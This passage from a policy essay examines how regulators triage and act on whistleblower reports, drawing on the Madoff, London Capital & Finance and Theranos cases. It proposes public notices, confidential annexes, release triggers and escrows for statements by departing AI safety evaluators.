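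Other warnings about LCF arrived intact, but staff decided that they were someone else's responsibility. The bonds fell outside the FCA's remit, although the firm selling them was authorized. One supervisor closed a case with the note "Considered as within risk tolerance," because the concerns related to unregulated business. An anonymous letter alleging fraud reached an official who was deciding whether to give LCF wider permissions. The official approved the application without looking into the allegation, and later explained that fraud was "principally a matter for the police."

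One sign of bad triage is a case closed for a stated reason that doesn't address the allegation. Another is the same name appearing repeatedly in reports. London Capital & Finance was among the three most prominent firms in the Financial Conduct Authority's monthly summary of consumer calls about investments for five consecutive months in 2016, but each team kept handling its own part of the problem.

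The SEC made a different triage error with Madoff. The complaints suggested that he might not be trading at all, but in 2004 and 2005 examiners focused on whether he was trading ahead of his clients' orders. Two SEC offices ran nearly identical examinations at the same time, and neither knew about the other's until Madoff told one of them. Kotz was considering recommending that someone with experience of the subject review a tip before the SEC rejects it, and that the SEC record who rejected it and why.

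An AI regulator could easily repeat the FCA's mistake. A triage officer who checks only for violations would close a report about a dangerous model if its developer had fully complied with its own vague framework.

### Checking a claim without relying on the accused

The SEC's worst failure in the Madoff case was not verifying his trades independently. A fraudster who invents trades will also invent records of them, so an investigator has to check with someone else. The obvious source was the Depository Trust Company (DTC), which keeps central records of who holds which shares. SEC staff did obtain DTC records in 1992, but they got them from Madoff instead of directly from DTC.

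They came close several more times. In one of the two later examinations, staff drafted a letter asking the industry's self-regulator for independent trading data but never sent it, because they thought the data would take too long to review. In the other, a financial institution replied that Madoff's account showed no transactions in the period the SEC had asked about, and the assistant director in charge did nothing further. In 2006, investigators asked Madoff, who was under oath, for his DTC account number, but they never called DTC. "I thought it was the end game, over," Madoff recalled of the request, in a passage of the inspector general's report reprinted in Hedge Fund Law Blog's *SEC’s Madoff Investigation = Stunning Failure*.

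The clearest sign of this failure is a file in which every document comes from the accused company. A manager could spot such a file in minutes without understanding options trading.

Expertise still mattered, because staff who don't understand a reply can't tell that it is alarming. Two days before Madoff's testimony, an official at the self-regulator told the SEC team that they needed to prepare more, and came away thinking that some of the trading strategies were too advanced for them. The FCA official who approved LCF's application had no accounting qualification and noticed several odd things about the business, but didn't conclude that anything was fundamentally wrong. By contrast, one of the people who finally recognized the danger in 2018 was a qualified accountant.

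An AI regulator has no equivalent of DTC. It could still request the test dates from the cloud company that rented out the computers, or question an outside evaluator that worked on the same model. If the departing evaluator has described her method in a confidential report, the regulator's own staff could try it on the released model. An investigator could use a calendar and a server log to check that a company planned ten days of testing and allowed three. Checking that the model can help a novice make a weapon is harder, because it takes specialists, a secure laboratory and probably the company's cooperation.

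### Using the power, and telling the reporter

The FCA had been able to ban misleading financial advertisements since 2012, but it first used that power in late 2018, against LCF. Before that, it preferred to send a letter and close the case if the firm corrected the advertisement. LCF broke the advertising rules repeatedly and kept receiving letters. Repeated, similar warnings to the same company, with no penalty at the end, suggest that the regulator has stopped at the fourth step.

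Delay can do as much harm as inaction. Intelligence staff at the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) passed serious concerns about London Capital & Finance (LCF) to supervisors on October 18, 2018, and the FCA raided the firm's offices on December 10. LCF had told the FCA that it was taking in £10 million to £15 million a month. If that was right, investors handed over roughly £17 million to £26 million in those 53 days. The FCA had some good reasons to wait, including a concern about firearms at the site.

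Even the Theranos inspection, a successful case, took a long time to protect anyone. *Balwani Didn't Void Tests After Feds Flagged Issues, Jury Told* (Atkins, 2022) reports an inspector's testimony that she told the company's president, Sunny Balwani, about problems "every day" during her visit, and was surprised to learn months later that Theranos had not voided tests she had flagged. The company eventually voided two years of results from its own testing device. Nearly ten months passed between Cheung's letter and the July sanctions. An AI developer can release several models in that time, so a regulator moving at the same speed would often reach its conclusion after the model had been replaced.

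Giving feedback to the person who made a report is an easy way for a regulator to catch its earlier mistakes. If the FCA had been able to tell the LCF caller that it had reviewed the wording of a website, the caller could have replied that the complaint was about fraud. The SEC's investigators turned down offers of more evidence from the person who had sent the most detailed complaint about Madoff in three versions over five years. When the same person keeps writing, or gives up and calls a journalist, the regulator has probably failed to explain itself or failed to act.

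The EU AI Office's secure inbox allows this kind of exchange, provided that someone reads the answers.

### Why the Theranos complaint led somewhere

| | Madoff | LCF | Theranos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who warned | Mostly outsiders analyzing his returns | Members of the public and an anonymous writer | Former laboratory employee |
| Staff expertise | Examiners inexperienced, weak on options | Little training in reading accounts | Specialist laboratory inspectors |
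| Inspection | Several, none with an independent check of trades | None until December 2018 | On site, within the month |
| Press before the authority acted | Two skeptical articles in 2001 | Did not prompt the intervention | Exposé began during the inspection |
| First warning to intervention | SEC never stopped him in 16 years | About 29 months from the first scam call | Days to inspect, about ten months to sanction |

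All three authorities could demand records and visit the premises, but CMS also had an inspection routine. Its inspectors regularly visit laboratories and compare test results with numerical standards, so they could check whether a machine gave sufficiently consistent results without deciding whether Cheung was right about Theranos as a whole. According to Fortune (2016), the inspection report described the company's own equipment failing to meet acceptable levels of precision.

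Cheung's letter may not have been the only reason for the inspection. In a letter, CMS called the visit a "recertification and complaint survey," so it was also a periodic check that might have happened anyway. The complaint probably affected when the inspectors came and what they looked for. The inspectors did not confirm every allegation. Theranos pointed out that CMS had made no findings on some that had appeared in the press, including one that the company had cheated on proficiency tests.

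The choice of regulator also mattered. Dark Daily reports that Tyler Shultz, another former employee, used an alias to contact state regulators in New York. But the damaging inspection was carried out by federal regulators at a laboratory in California. Safety staff at AI developers face a similar choice between several authorities, each with part of the responsibility.

The effects of the press coverage are hard to separate from those of the inspection, because Cheung was a source for both the Wall Street Journal and CMS. The inspectors arrived before the first article appeared in October 2015, so the coverage can't have prompted their visit, but it may have made it harder for CMS to accept a quiet settlement. Cheung also suffered for talking. Elizabeth Holmes, the company's founder, acknowledged at her trial that Theranos had hired a law firm and threatened Cheung with litigation, and that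 Cheung's concerns had proved correct.

Three famous cases are a poor sample of what regulators do. Two are famous because the regulator failed, and nobody holds a public inquiry when an official acts on a tip and fixes the problem.

### What happens to ordinary reports

The SEC's whistleblower office received 24,980 tips in the year to September 2024, though two people sent more than 14,000 of them. In the same year the SEC awarded about $255 million to 47 whistleblowers. The ratio of award recipients to tips understates the success rate, because the SEC pays only when a case brings in more than $1 million in penalties, and most awards relate to tips from earlier years.

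The FCA has been receiving roughly 1,100 whistleblowing reports a year, and it classifies their outcomes. Only a small share of the cases it closes lead to what it calls significant action, such as enforcement or a restriction on a firm's permissions. Many more lead to a visit, a letter or a request for information, and others inform its work. This last category is hard to judge from outside, because it could include reports that helped supervisors see a pattern as well as reports that nobody looked at again after filing.

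Neither set of figures shows how many true reports the authority wrongly dismissed, which is what a departing evaluator would most like to know. An independent reviewer would have to reopen a random sample of closed cases to estimate that number.

### The AI recipients in late 2026

*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators, recommends that any agency receiving reports about AI should have technical expertise or ready access to it, and stresses that some agency must have the power to act. In the US, different bodies have the expertise and the power.

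| Recipient | Technical capacity | Power to investigate | Power to penalize |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Some specialists, among many other duties | Can demand documents and evaluate models | Fines; can order a model restricted or withdrawn |
| California Attorney General | Mainly lawyers | Subpoenas, but no routine inspections of developers | Can sue under SB 53 |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Disaster planning and response | Receives reports, with no inspection power under SB 53 | None under SB 53 |
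| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Tests frontier models | Depends on developers' agreement | None |

**The EU AI Office** has the strongest legal position. Under the AI Act, it can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a company's documents don't settle the matter, the Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, with access to source code if necessary. These powers are only a few months old. The Office has sent developers its first requests for information but does not appear to have fined any. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, including lawyers, economists and administrators, but only three people receive whistleblower reports.

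**California's Attorney General** has experienced litigators who can compel a company to hand over documents. That would suit a case about a broken promise in a published framework, which resembles an ordinary consumer protection case. But SB 53 doesn't give the office regular inspections to which it could add a complaint, as CMS did with Cheung's. No penalty under SB 53 appears to have been made public yet.

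The Office of Emergency Services mostly prepares for events like earthquakes and wildfires. Large developers must send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, which could help it check an evaluator's account. If it found a discrepancy, though, it would have to rely on the Attorney General to sue.

**CAISI**, part of the Commerce Department, has tested models before release under voluntary agreements, so its staff are probably the American officials best able to judge a technical exit statement. But it is not a regulator, and a developer can decline to help it. California's Attorney General could in principle share a report with CAISI and ask for an assessment.

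Congress may give CAISI a bigger role. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) examined OpenAI's proposal for mandatory CAISI evaluations before release. Under that plan, CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline for lack of staff, the developer could go ahead without penalty. Khan points out that the rule would be weakest when CAISI was most overloaded, and suggests a limited extension instead. An authority that handles exit statements needs a similar rule, or a company could benefit from the regulator's backlog.

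AI regulators have one advantage over the FCA, which is that they have far fewer companies to watch. The FCA took on about 50,000 consumer credit firms in a single day in 2014 and decided not to supervise most of them proactively, whereas Khan counts roughly five frontier developers. A small team could know each company's framework, managers and release schedule, and would notice if a third evaluator left the same group.

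### How many people the work needs

Suppose an authority receives 150 exit statements a year. Someone spends six hours on each, reading it, comparing it with the company's framework and perhaps calling the sender. One in ten then needs a proper follow-up of 200 hours:

(150 × 6) + (15 × 200) = 900 + 3,000 = 3,900 hours

At 1,600 working hours a year, that takes about 2.4 full-time staff. The figures are invented, but they show what the total depends on:

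| Scenario | Hours | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| 150 statements, follow-up on 10% | 3,900 | 2.4 |
| 150 statements, follow-up on 30% | 9,900 | 6.2 |
| 300 statements, still 15 follow-ups | 4,800 | 3.0 |
| 150 statements, follow-up on 10%, plus 32 unprompted inspections | 10,300 | 6.4 |

Tripling the share of statements that need investigation adds much more work than doubling the number of statements, if the new ones are harmless. An authority that budgeted for the first row but faced the second could investigate 15 of its 45 serious cases in the first year, and 30 would still be waiting when the next year's cases arrived. That backlog would give staff an incentive to classify fewer cases as serious.

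Using an AI model to halve the triage time in the first row would save only 450 hours, about 12% of the total. It would also be awkward for a regulator to feed complaints about a developer into that developer's own model.

The last row adds the 32 random inspections per 100 launches that would help hide who had reported a company. At 200 hours each, these inspections would take four more people. Protecting sources could therefore take more staff than following up on their reports.

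Two hundred hours is five weeks' work for one person, which is enough to establish that a company cut a test short but probably not to prove that a model is dangerous. An investigation that took 2,000 hours would take one official more than a year. A team of two or three also can't include a biologist, a security specialist, a machine learning engineer and a lawyer, so it would have to borrow the specialists it lacked.

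Still, the sums are small. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data putting median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, including shares. Paying 6.2 people that much would cost about $3.5 million a year, while Khan estimates that a House draft bill implied an annual budget for CAISI of roughly $100 million. Government pay scales are a bigger obstacle than the total cost, because they make it hard to offer anyone a salary like that. Khan also warns that the obvious recruits come from the developers, so the agency would need rules on conflicts of interest.

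### Whether publicity makes a passive regulator act

One argument for making warnings public is that regulators can fail to act on them for years. The best evidence for this comes from the Madoff case. When investors hesitated, Madoff told them that the SEC had examined his business, and the clean result reassured them. They didn't know about the complaint listing about 30 red flags. Because he could publicize the examinations while the complaint stayed confidential, investors were worse informed than if the SEC had never examined him. LCF benefited similarly from its authorized status, which some call-handlers cited when they told worried callers that its bonds were reputable.

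A developer could do the same by announcing that a government body had reviewed its model, even if that body had received an exit statement and not yet read it.

Publicity has a weaker record of getting regulators to act. Two respected publications questioned Madoff's returns in 2001, seven years before he confessed. The SEC knew about the articles but still didn't check his trades. Legislators tended to intervene late. A request from the House of Commons Treasury Committee led to the Gloster investigation, but only after LCF had collapsed. Members of Congress pressed the regulators for information on Theranos in 2016, according to RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, but CMS had already revoked the company's laboratory certificate. These interventions may still help future victims. For example, the FCA accepted all nine recommendations that Gloster addressed solely to it.

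Publicity can also hinder an investigation. Gloster warned that once LCF knew the FCA was acting, any assets it had placed with connected people and companies might disappear. At an AI developer, the risk is to evidence rather than assets, because someone could delete messages or rewrite a test plan. Witnesses who have read a colleague's public account may also start to remember events as she described them, and a defense lawyer will argue that they have.

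The danger of tipping off the company depends on what it already knows. Madoff's victims couldn't have told him anything he didn't know, whereas LCF's directors could have used a few days' notice. The evaluator's managers know that she asked for ten days of testing, that they refused, and that she left. A public statement saying so gives them little they could use to obstruct an inquiry. News that an inspector wants the server logs for a particular week gives them much more. The danger is therefore a good reason to keep an investigation confidential for a time, but a weaker reason to hide that there was a dispute.

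A well-publicized statement could bring a regulator many letters from people who know only what they have read about it. Agencies don't examine every letter at length, and a clerk can group duplicates quickly. Spending six hours on each of the 14,000 tips from the SEC's two most prolific correspondents would have taken 52 people a year. An AI authority could also keep a separate channel for people who have worked at a developer, as the AI Office does. The harder problem is that officials may drop an unpublicized report about a serious danger to deal with a famous one that a senator has just phoned about.

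Legislators and journalists can hold a regulator accountable without seeing the whole statement, though. A legislator who knows only that an evaluator left after a dispute over testing can ask the regulator whether it has obtained the test records and how long that took.

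## Combining a public notice with a confidential report

Legislators who question the regulator and hospitals that use the model need to know that there was a dispute over testing, but they do not need to know the method that drew out the dangerous capability. A routing rule can therefore send different parts of a statement to different readers, or keep a part confidential and publish that part later if the regulator does not act.

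### Splitting the statement

A split filing consists of a short notice on a public register and a fuller annex sent to the regulator in confidence. The evaluator's notice would give her job title and the date she left, and state that the company ran three of the ten planned days of tests. Her annex would contain the detailed results, the method, internal emails and the names of colleagues who could confirm her account.

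Auditors of listed companies already use both routes, the public Exhibit 16 letter and the confidential Section 10A report, but separate rules govern them, so an auditor can trigger one without the other. A law on exit statements could link the public notice to the confidential annex by numbering the register entries, so that anyone could ask the regulator what it had done about a particular entry. If annexes are voluntary, the register should not show which entries have one, or the company would learn that the evaluator had written to the regulator.

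The main danger is that the public notice will contain little useful information. A company's lawyers will try to move anything interesting into the confidential annex, leaving the notice as bland as many British auditors' statements. Set questions make this harder, because a company can't answer "How many days of testing did you plan, and how many did you complete?" with a sentence about new opportunities.

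### The SEC's plan for "noisy withdrawal"

The SEC once proposed a very short public notice for lawyers. After the Enron scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required the SEC to set standards of conduct for lawyers who represent listed companies before it. The SEC adopted the one rule the Act specified, which requires a lawyer who finds evidence of a serious violation to report it to the company's chief legal officer, and then to the board if the response is inadequate.

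It also proposed a further step, for lawyers whom the board ignored. They would leave noisily, which meant letting outsiders know that they had left for "professional considerations" without revealing what those were. The SEC's *Implementation of Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys* (2003) contains two versions:

| | Version of November 2002 | Alternative of early 2003 |
|---|---|---|
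| Lawyer's belief | Reasonably believes a serious violation is happening or about to happen, and is likely to cause substantial financial injury | Reasonably concludes there is substantial evidence of such a violation |
| Outside lawyer | Withdraws, notifies the SEC within one business day, and disowns any filing she worked on that may be materially false | Withdraws and notifies the company in writing |
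| In-house lawyer | Keeps her job but tells the SEC which filings she disowns | Keeps her job but stops work on the matter and notifies the company in writing |
| Who tells outsiders | The lawyer tells the SEC | The company files a public Form 8-K within two business days; if it fails to, the lawyer may tell the SEC |

The alternative also covered dismissals. A lawyer who reasonably believed that the company had fired her for reporting a violation would notify its chief legal officer, and the company would have to disclose that notice too.

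The phrase "professional considerations" reveals no client secrets, but it would have been informative because lawyers would rarely have used it. The SEC expected about ten disclosures a year from roughly 18,200 companies. An AI law could create a similar phrase, such as "left with an unresolved safety objection on record," and let companies and staff use it only when a dated objection exists.

#### Why the SEC adopted neither version

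More commenters opposed the first version than supported it, and most wanted the SEC to take more time. Public Citizen (2003), a consumer group, urged the SEC to go ahead. Opponents argued that Congress had not authorized the rule, that it conflicted with state ethics codes and foreign law, and that companies would keep their lawyers out of meetings where they might hear something reportable.

The SEC offered the alternative partly to meet these objections, but it did not persuade the bar. The Association of the Bar of the City of New York's *Comment to File No. S7-45-02* (2003) said the two versions differed only in form, because clients would fear a lawyer whose departure forced a public filing, no matter who filed it. It added that a lawyer might also have to drop the client's unrelated patent case. According to Moser and Keller's *Sarbanes-Oxley 307* (2004), the American Bar Association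 also opposed both versions.

The SEC had asked whether a company should be able to skip the filing if independent directors decided that the lawyer had acted unreasonably or that the company had since fixed the problem. The New York lawyers thought this exception would be useless because nobody could investigate a complicated dispute in two business days.

The SEC never formally rejected either version. Goldstein (2004), in *Disclosing Client Confidences*, noted that the SEC had said nothing further about them by that November. In 2022, Halper, Hogan and Magid, in *"Minimum Standards" for Lawyers Practicing Before the SEC*, reported that the internal reporting rule was still the only one the SEC had issued under that section, and that the SEC had never brought a case under the rule. The three, who were partners and counsel at a corporate law firm, thought the SEC had good reasons to hold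 back, including the confidentiality of legal advice and the states' traditional role in regulating lawyers. They added that Congress had given the SEC 180 days to write the rules, so its power to add more may have expired in 2003.

Most of these objections don't apply to AI evaluators. They owe no legal confidentiality to clients and have no state ethics code, and a legislature could pass a statute without worrying about exceeding its authority. The worry about meetings does apply, because a company that knows an evaluator's objection could end up on a register may stop explaining its decisions to her, or ask for her views only by phone. It can't shut her out completely, because someone has to run the tests. The law could also make a refusal to record her objection reportable in itself.

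### How Peiter Zatko's confidential filing became public

The confidential report can leak. Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker, joined Twitter in late 2020 to improve its security after a major breach. Twitter fired him in January 2022. That July he sent a disclosure to the SEC, the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice, according to CNN's *How Twitter's security affects your security* (2022). He alleged, among other things, that all of Twitter's engineers had access to the live system, that nobody logged what they did there, and that executives had hidden security problems from the board.

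Congressional committees received a redacted version, and a senior Democratic aide gave a copy to The Washington Post and CNN. Both published stories on August 23, so the filing stayed out of the news for only about a month. KTVZ reported that Zatko had agreed to let the press name him. He testified at a public Senate hearing in September.

The leak probably did less harm than it could have, because his lawyers at the nonprofit Whistleblower Aid had prepared separate versions of the filing. The aide gave the press the copy prepared for the committees, which was marked "Further Redacted for Congress" and left out sensitive details of the national security claims. Those details went with supporting documents to the Senate Intelligence Committee and to national security officials at the Justice Department.

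An evaluator should likewise put the method in a separate document that only the regulator's specialists can open, so that a careless or determined official elsewhere can leak the dispute but not the method. California's SB 53 lets the Attorney General pass staff reports to the Legislature and the Governor after weighing the risks, but it does not require the office to remove anything first.

The affair also shows that a sender has little control over a filing once it gets out. Elon Musk was trying to back out of buying Twitter, partly by disputing its figures on fake accounts, and Fortune (2022) described the complaint as legal ammunition for him. Twitter said it had fired Zatko for "ineffective leadership and poor performance" and called his account a false narrative. It had to reply through the press while the Federal Trade Commission was still reviewing the allegations. A public notice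 with the company's answer attached would have given readers both accounts from the start.

### Releasing a report when nobody acts

A release trigger makes confidential material public after a missed deadline or when danger is imminent. Article 15 of the EU Whistleblower Directive is the obvious model, although it protects people who go public rather than requiring the authority to publish.

In June 2024, AI company staff made a similar conditional case in an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence." Saunders quotes and explains the letter's four principles in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. The signatories asked companies to commit to these principles and did not ask for a law. Under the fourth, a company would not retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes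 have failed." The signatories accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process for reaching the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization, but held that staff should remain free to go to the public until such a process exists.

Saunders gives the example of a company that promises to answer concerns within 30 days. An employee waits, hears nothing, and talks to a reporter, revealing as little confidential information as possible. He contrasts this employee with someone who ignores a working process and posts a rant containing intellectual property.

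Our evaluator could probably speak now under the letter's standard, because California law lets her report through an internal channel or to the Attorney General but does not require any independent organization to receive her concern. However, the letter is not law, and SB 53 would not protect her if she spoke publicly.

Advocates for AI whistleblowers disagree about whether to ask for legal protection for public disclosure. In their July 2026 guide for the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) and a partner group, Ganz and Koch acknowledge that international best practice protects public disclosure in cases of grave danger or persistent inaction. They advise against including this protection in an American bill because it is "unprecedented in the US." Yet both also worked on an analysis by Gitau and colleagues, published the same month, that asks Congress to include it. Gitau and colleagues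 argue that otherwise, someone whose report is ignored must either keep to channels that have failed or lose all protection. They would exclude classified information, and they present public disclosure as an alternative to heavier regulation of companies.

The disagreement looks tactical. It makes sense for a guide for legislators in many states to leave out a clause that could stop a bill from passing, while a list of amendments to a single bill can be more ambitious. "Unprecedented" is too strong if it includes government employees. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that the federal whistleblower statute protected an air marshal who had told a reporter about plans to remove marshals from certain flights. Congress would be extending an existing idea, though extending it to private companies is still a big step.

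A legislature could avoid the argument by having an official publish the material. The evaluator would file in confidence and consent in advance to the release of a short summary if the regulator missed its deadline. She would not have to call a reporter or judge whether the regulator's response was adequate. But a regulator too disorganized to answer her may also be too disorganized to publish the summary, so someone else has to hold it. This arrangement can also hurt a company when the regulator is slow, because the summary comes out whether or not the allegation is true.

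### Publishing only totals

Under SB 53, the public will see staff reports only through an annual summary, starting in January 2027. The Attorney General must leave out anything that would compromise a trade secret, public safety or an employee's confidentiality.

Publishing totals is the safest of these designs for the person who reports and the least useful to everyone else. If the evaluator's company released its model in February 2027, the first public sign of her report might be a total published in January 2028 that includes it.

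The statute makes this worse because the summary covers only reports that the Attorney General has reviewed since the previous summary. If 45 reports came in and the office reviewed 15, readers could see a total of 15 and conclude that little was wrong, when the more important fact would be that 30 reports were unread. Ganz and Koch recommend publishing the number of cases received, their outcomes and how long they took. An official could add the number awaiting review without identifying anybody.

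Breaking the totals down by company would make them more informative, but with only about five frontier developers, it could also reveal who filed a report. If two evaluators left a company in a year and the table showed one report about it, its managers would suspect those two. Annual totals therefore work best as a check on the regulator.

### A third party that reports a pattern

Saunders suggests a way to tell the public about a company without publishing any individual report. Several people would take their concerns to a credible organization that must keep confidential information secret. If it saw a pattern, it could announce that it had received a number of concerns and believed the company was behaving irresponsibly on a certain issue, but that it could not share the details.

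Such a statement is hard for readers to check, and harder for the company to answer than a claim about a particular test. It would be fairer if it included how many people came forward, over what period, and what the organization did to verify their accounts. "Since March, three people who tested models at this company have told us that it cut tests short, and we have seen documents for two of those cases" gives the company something to dispute. Because all three could have worked on the same test, the organization should also say how many separate events they described.

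The choice of organization matters under US law because neither the trade secret immunity nor SB 53 covers a report to a nonprofit. The dispute over Tomek Korbak's contacts with METR shows how quickly talking to one can lead to an allegation of misconduct.

Saunders gives one example that avoids most of this problem, in which reports go to a technical expert at a government body with no regulatory power. CAISI fits that description. SB 53 already protects reports to a "federal authority", which arguably includes CAISI because it is part of the Commerce Department. A public warning from CAISI would be hard to ignore because it tests the models, but it relies on developers' cooperation and could be reluctant to embarrass them.

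### Holding a report until a second one arrives

*Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) proposes a solution for people who would speak if they knew they were not alone. A person gives an allegation to a trusted intermediary, the escrow agent, who is instructed to forward it only if someone else makes an allegation against the same target. The paper's main example is sexual harassment at universities, but it also discusses whistleblowing, including escrows that release allegations to the press.

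Under this design, nobody has to go first, because a depositor doesn't know whether someone else has already filed an allegation. For the same reason, the second person can't be copying the first unless the two have talked, so matching details are stronger evidence.

However, an allegation that never finds a match stays locked away. Suppose four colleagues worked with our evaluator and each has a 20% chance of depositing a similar allegation. The chance that at least one does so is:

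1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59%

An escrow might make the evaluator 90% likely to deposit. With a 59% chance of a match, the chance that her allegation reaches the regulator is then 0.90 × 0.59, or about 53%. That is an improvement if she had a 40% chance of reporting alone, but not if she had a 60% chance, because she now waits for a colleague instead of writing to the regulator herself. If each colleague had only a 2% chance of depositing, as her former manager assumed, the chance of a match would be only 8%.

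The agent also has to decide what counts as a match. If any two complaints about the same company match, an objection to a rushed biology test could release an unrelated complaint about office security. If complaints must concern the same test, two reports of rushed tests on different models would not match, even though together they would suggest that the company has a policy of rushing tests.

Ayres and Unkovic would let depositors go ahead alone at any time, and they discuss ways to encourage this. For AI safety, letting a deposit wait forever would be the wrong default.

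An escrow is a poor choice for any danger that only one person knows about. It would be safer for the escrow agent to contact the evaluator after 30 days, tell her that nobody has matched her allegation, and ask whether to send it to the regulator anyway.

### The evaluator's case from day 0 to day 180

The designs work better together than apart. Suppose a legislature adopted a split filing with a release trigger, and gave the job of releasing material to an officer in the state auditor's office, who does not work for the regulator. The evaluator's case would run like this, in calendar days:

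| Day | What happens | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | She resigns. The company must preserve the test records. | |
| 3 | The company sends her its draft answers to the set questions. | She and the company |
| 7 | The company files its notice. Her reply, of up to 200 words, appears beside it. | Everyone |
| 10 | She sends the regulator her annex, and the release officer a one-page form to publish if the regulator fails to act. | Regulator; release officer |
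| 17 | The regulator confirms receipt. | She |
| 30 | The regulator tells her whether it will investigate, and why. The release officer has checked her form for dangerous detail. | She |
| 45 | The regulator requests test records for several launches, including hers. | Company |
| 60 | The company hands over the records and may explain them. | Regulator |
| 90 | The regulator tells her what it has found or done, and adds a one-line status to the register. | She; everyone |
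| 180 | Final deadline for an outcome, if the regulator gave reasons for an extension. | She; everyone |

In its notice, the company says that it planned ten days of tests, ran three before the release and moved the rest to a later date. The evaluator replies that she objected in writing and that, when she left, nobody had scheduled the other seven days. If the company claims that one of her sentences contains a trade secret, that sentence is withheld until there is a ruling, and the rest of her reply appears on day 7. The hospital can now decide whether to delay installing the model.

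Two weeks after confirming receipt, the regulator opens an investigation. The server logs support her account, and the company had promised all ten days in its published framework. By day 90 the regulator has ordered the missing tests and told her so. On day 180 the register shows that the company broke its framework and has since completed the tests. The regulator's specialists have kept her method confidential.

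Even in this favorable version, customers used an insufficiently tested model for at least three months. The confidential investigation established the facts, but only the notice on day 7 came early enough to affect anyone's decision to install the model.

An imminent danger needs a faster process. SB 53 gives a developer 24 hours to tell an authority about a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The evaluator could mark her annex urgent, and the regulator would then have three days to respond instead of 20. If the regulator missed that deadline, the law would protect her for publishing a warning that left out the method.

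#### With a weak regulator

Now suppose the regulator has too few staff and sends an automatic receipt on day 17 and nothing more. The notice and her reply have been public since day 7, so a journalist or legislator can at least ask about them.

Day 90 passes without an answer, and the release officer takes over. The company has five business days to object to the one-page form and write a response, and the officer has ten more to rule on any objections. The form and the company's response appear on the register around day 111. The form lists the number of days planned and completed, the dates of her objections, the job titles of the managers who received them, and whether anything changed. The officer can check it quickly because it has boxes for dates and numbers and little room for prose.

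A regulator could avoid this by sending her a letter with no substance on day 89, so the law has to define which responses stop the clock. It could accept only a decision to close the case that answers her allegation with reasons, an order to the company, or an explanation of what the records show and what remains to be done.

The trigger could also fire too often. The overloaded authority in the earlier example had 45 serious cases and could investigate 15, so the other 30 would end up on the register unexamined. If they were only as reliable as the critical statements in the Bayes' rule example, of which 47% followed a serious breach, about 14 would be justified and 16 would not. Thirty releases in a year would show the legislature that the regulator needed more staff, but they would also damage the reputations of 16 companies or launches without justification.

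#### With a false allegation

The evaluator could be honest but wrong. Suppose the company had moved the other seven days of tests to a team in London and never told her. The company answers in its notice that it planned ten days and completed ten, and she replies that she knows of only three.

Readers of the register see conflicting claims about a checkable fact. The regulator gets the London team's logs on day 60, and on day 90 it marks the entry "tests completed, no breach found." The departing employee's annex stays unpublished throughout. By then the disputed entry has been on the register for 83 days. The law could cut that to 23 days by letting a company submit its records with the notice and request a decision by day 30.

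A malicious employee could do more harm. He might invent a story about executives deleting test results, but the set questions would keep it out of his public reply, and the regulator could investigate it before anyone else heard it. Knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is already a crime. A state law could include a similar penalty, though none of these safeguards would stop him from posting the story on X.

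In the worst case, the allegation is false and the regulator is weak, so the release officer would publish the allegation on about day 111. The company's response would appear beside it, but some readers would believe the accusation. To reduce this risk, the law could require a supporting document, such as a test plan or a dated email, before the trigger applies. The company could also stop the release by showing the officer that logs plainly contradict the form. An honest employee who left without documents would not benefit from the trigger, though she could still file her annex.

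### Matching the route to the circumstances

Several of these conditions can hold at once, and a single statement may need more than one route:

| Condition | Route it favors | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Customers or legislators can act on one simple fact | Public notice | An investigation would take months |
| A detail could help someone cause harm | Confidential annex, with restricted access inside government | Nobody can take it back after publication |
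| The regulator has inspectors, legal powers and time | Split filing | Officials can check the claim while the public knows that a dispute exists |
| The regulator is overloaded or too close to the companies | Split filing with a release trigger | Silence has a consequence, and a separate officer controls the release |
| The danger is imminent | Urgent report, then a protected public warning if nobody responds within days | A 90-day deadline is useless |
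| The allegation rests on one person's word | Confidential report | Someone should check it before it damages the company |
| Several people know about the problem and each fears going first | Escrow with a time limit | A match gives them company and gives the regulator better evidence |
| Only one person knows about the problem | Direct confidential report | An escrow would probably never find a match |
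| A body has technical experts but no power to penalize | Third-party warning about a pattern | It can inform the public without exposing individuals |
| The public wants to know whether the system works | Annual totals, including unread reports | They reveal a backlog without identifying anyone |
| The concern is a judgment about the whole industry | Voluntary public statement | An inspector would have nothing specific to investigate |
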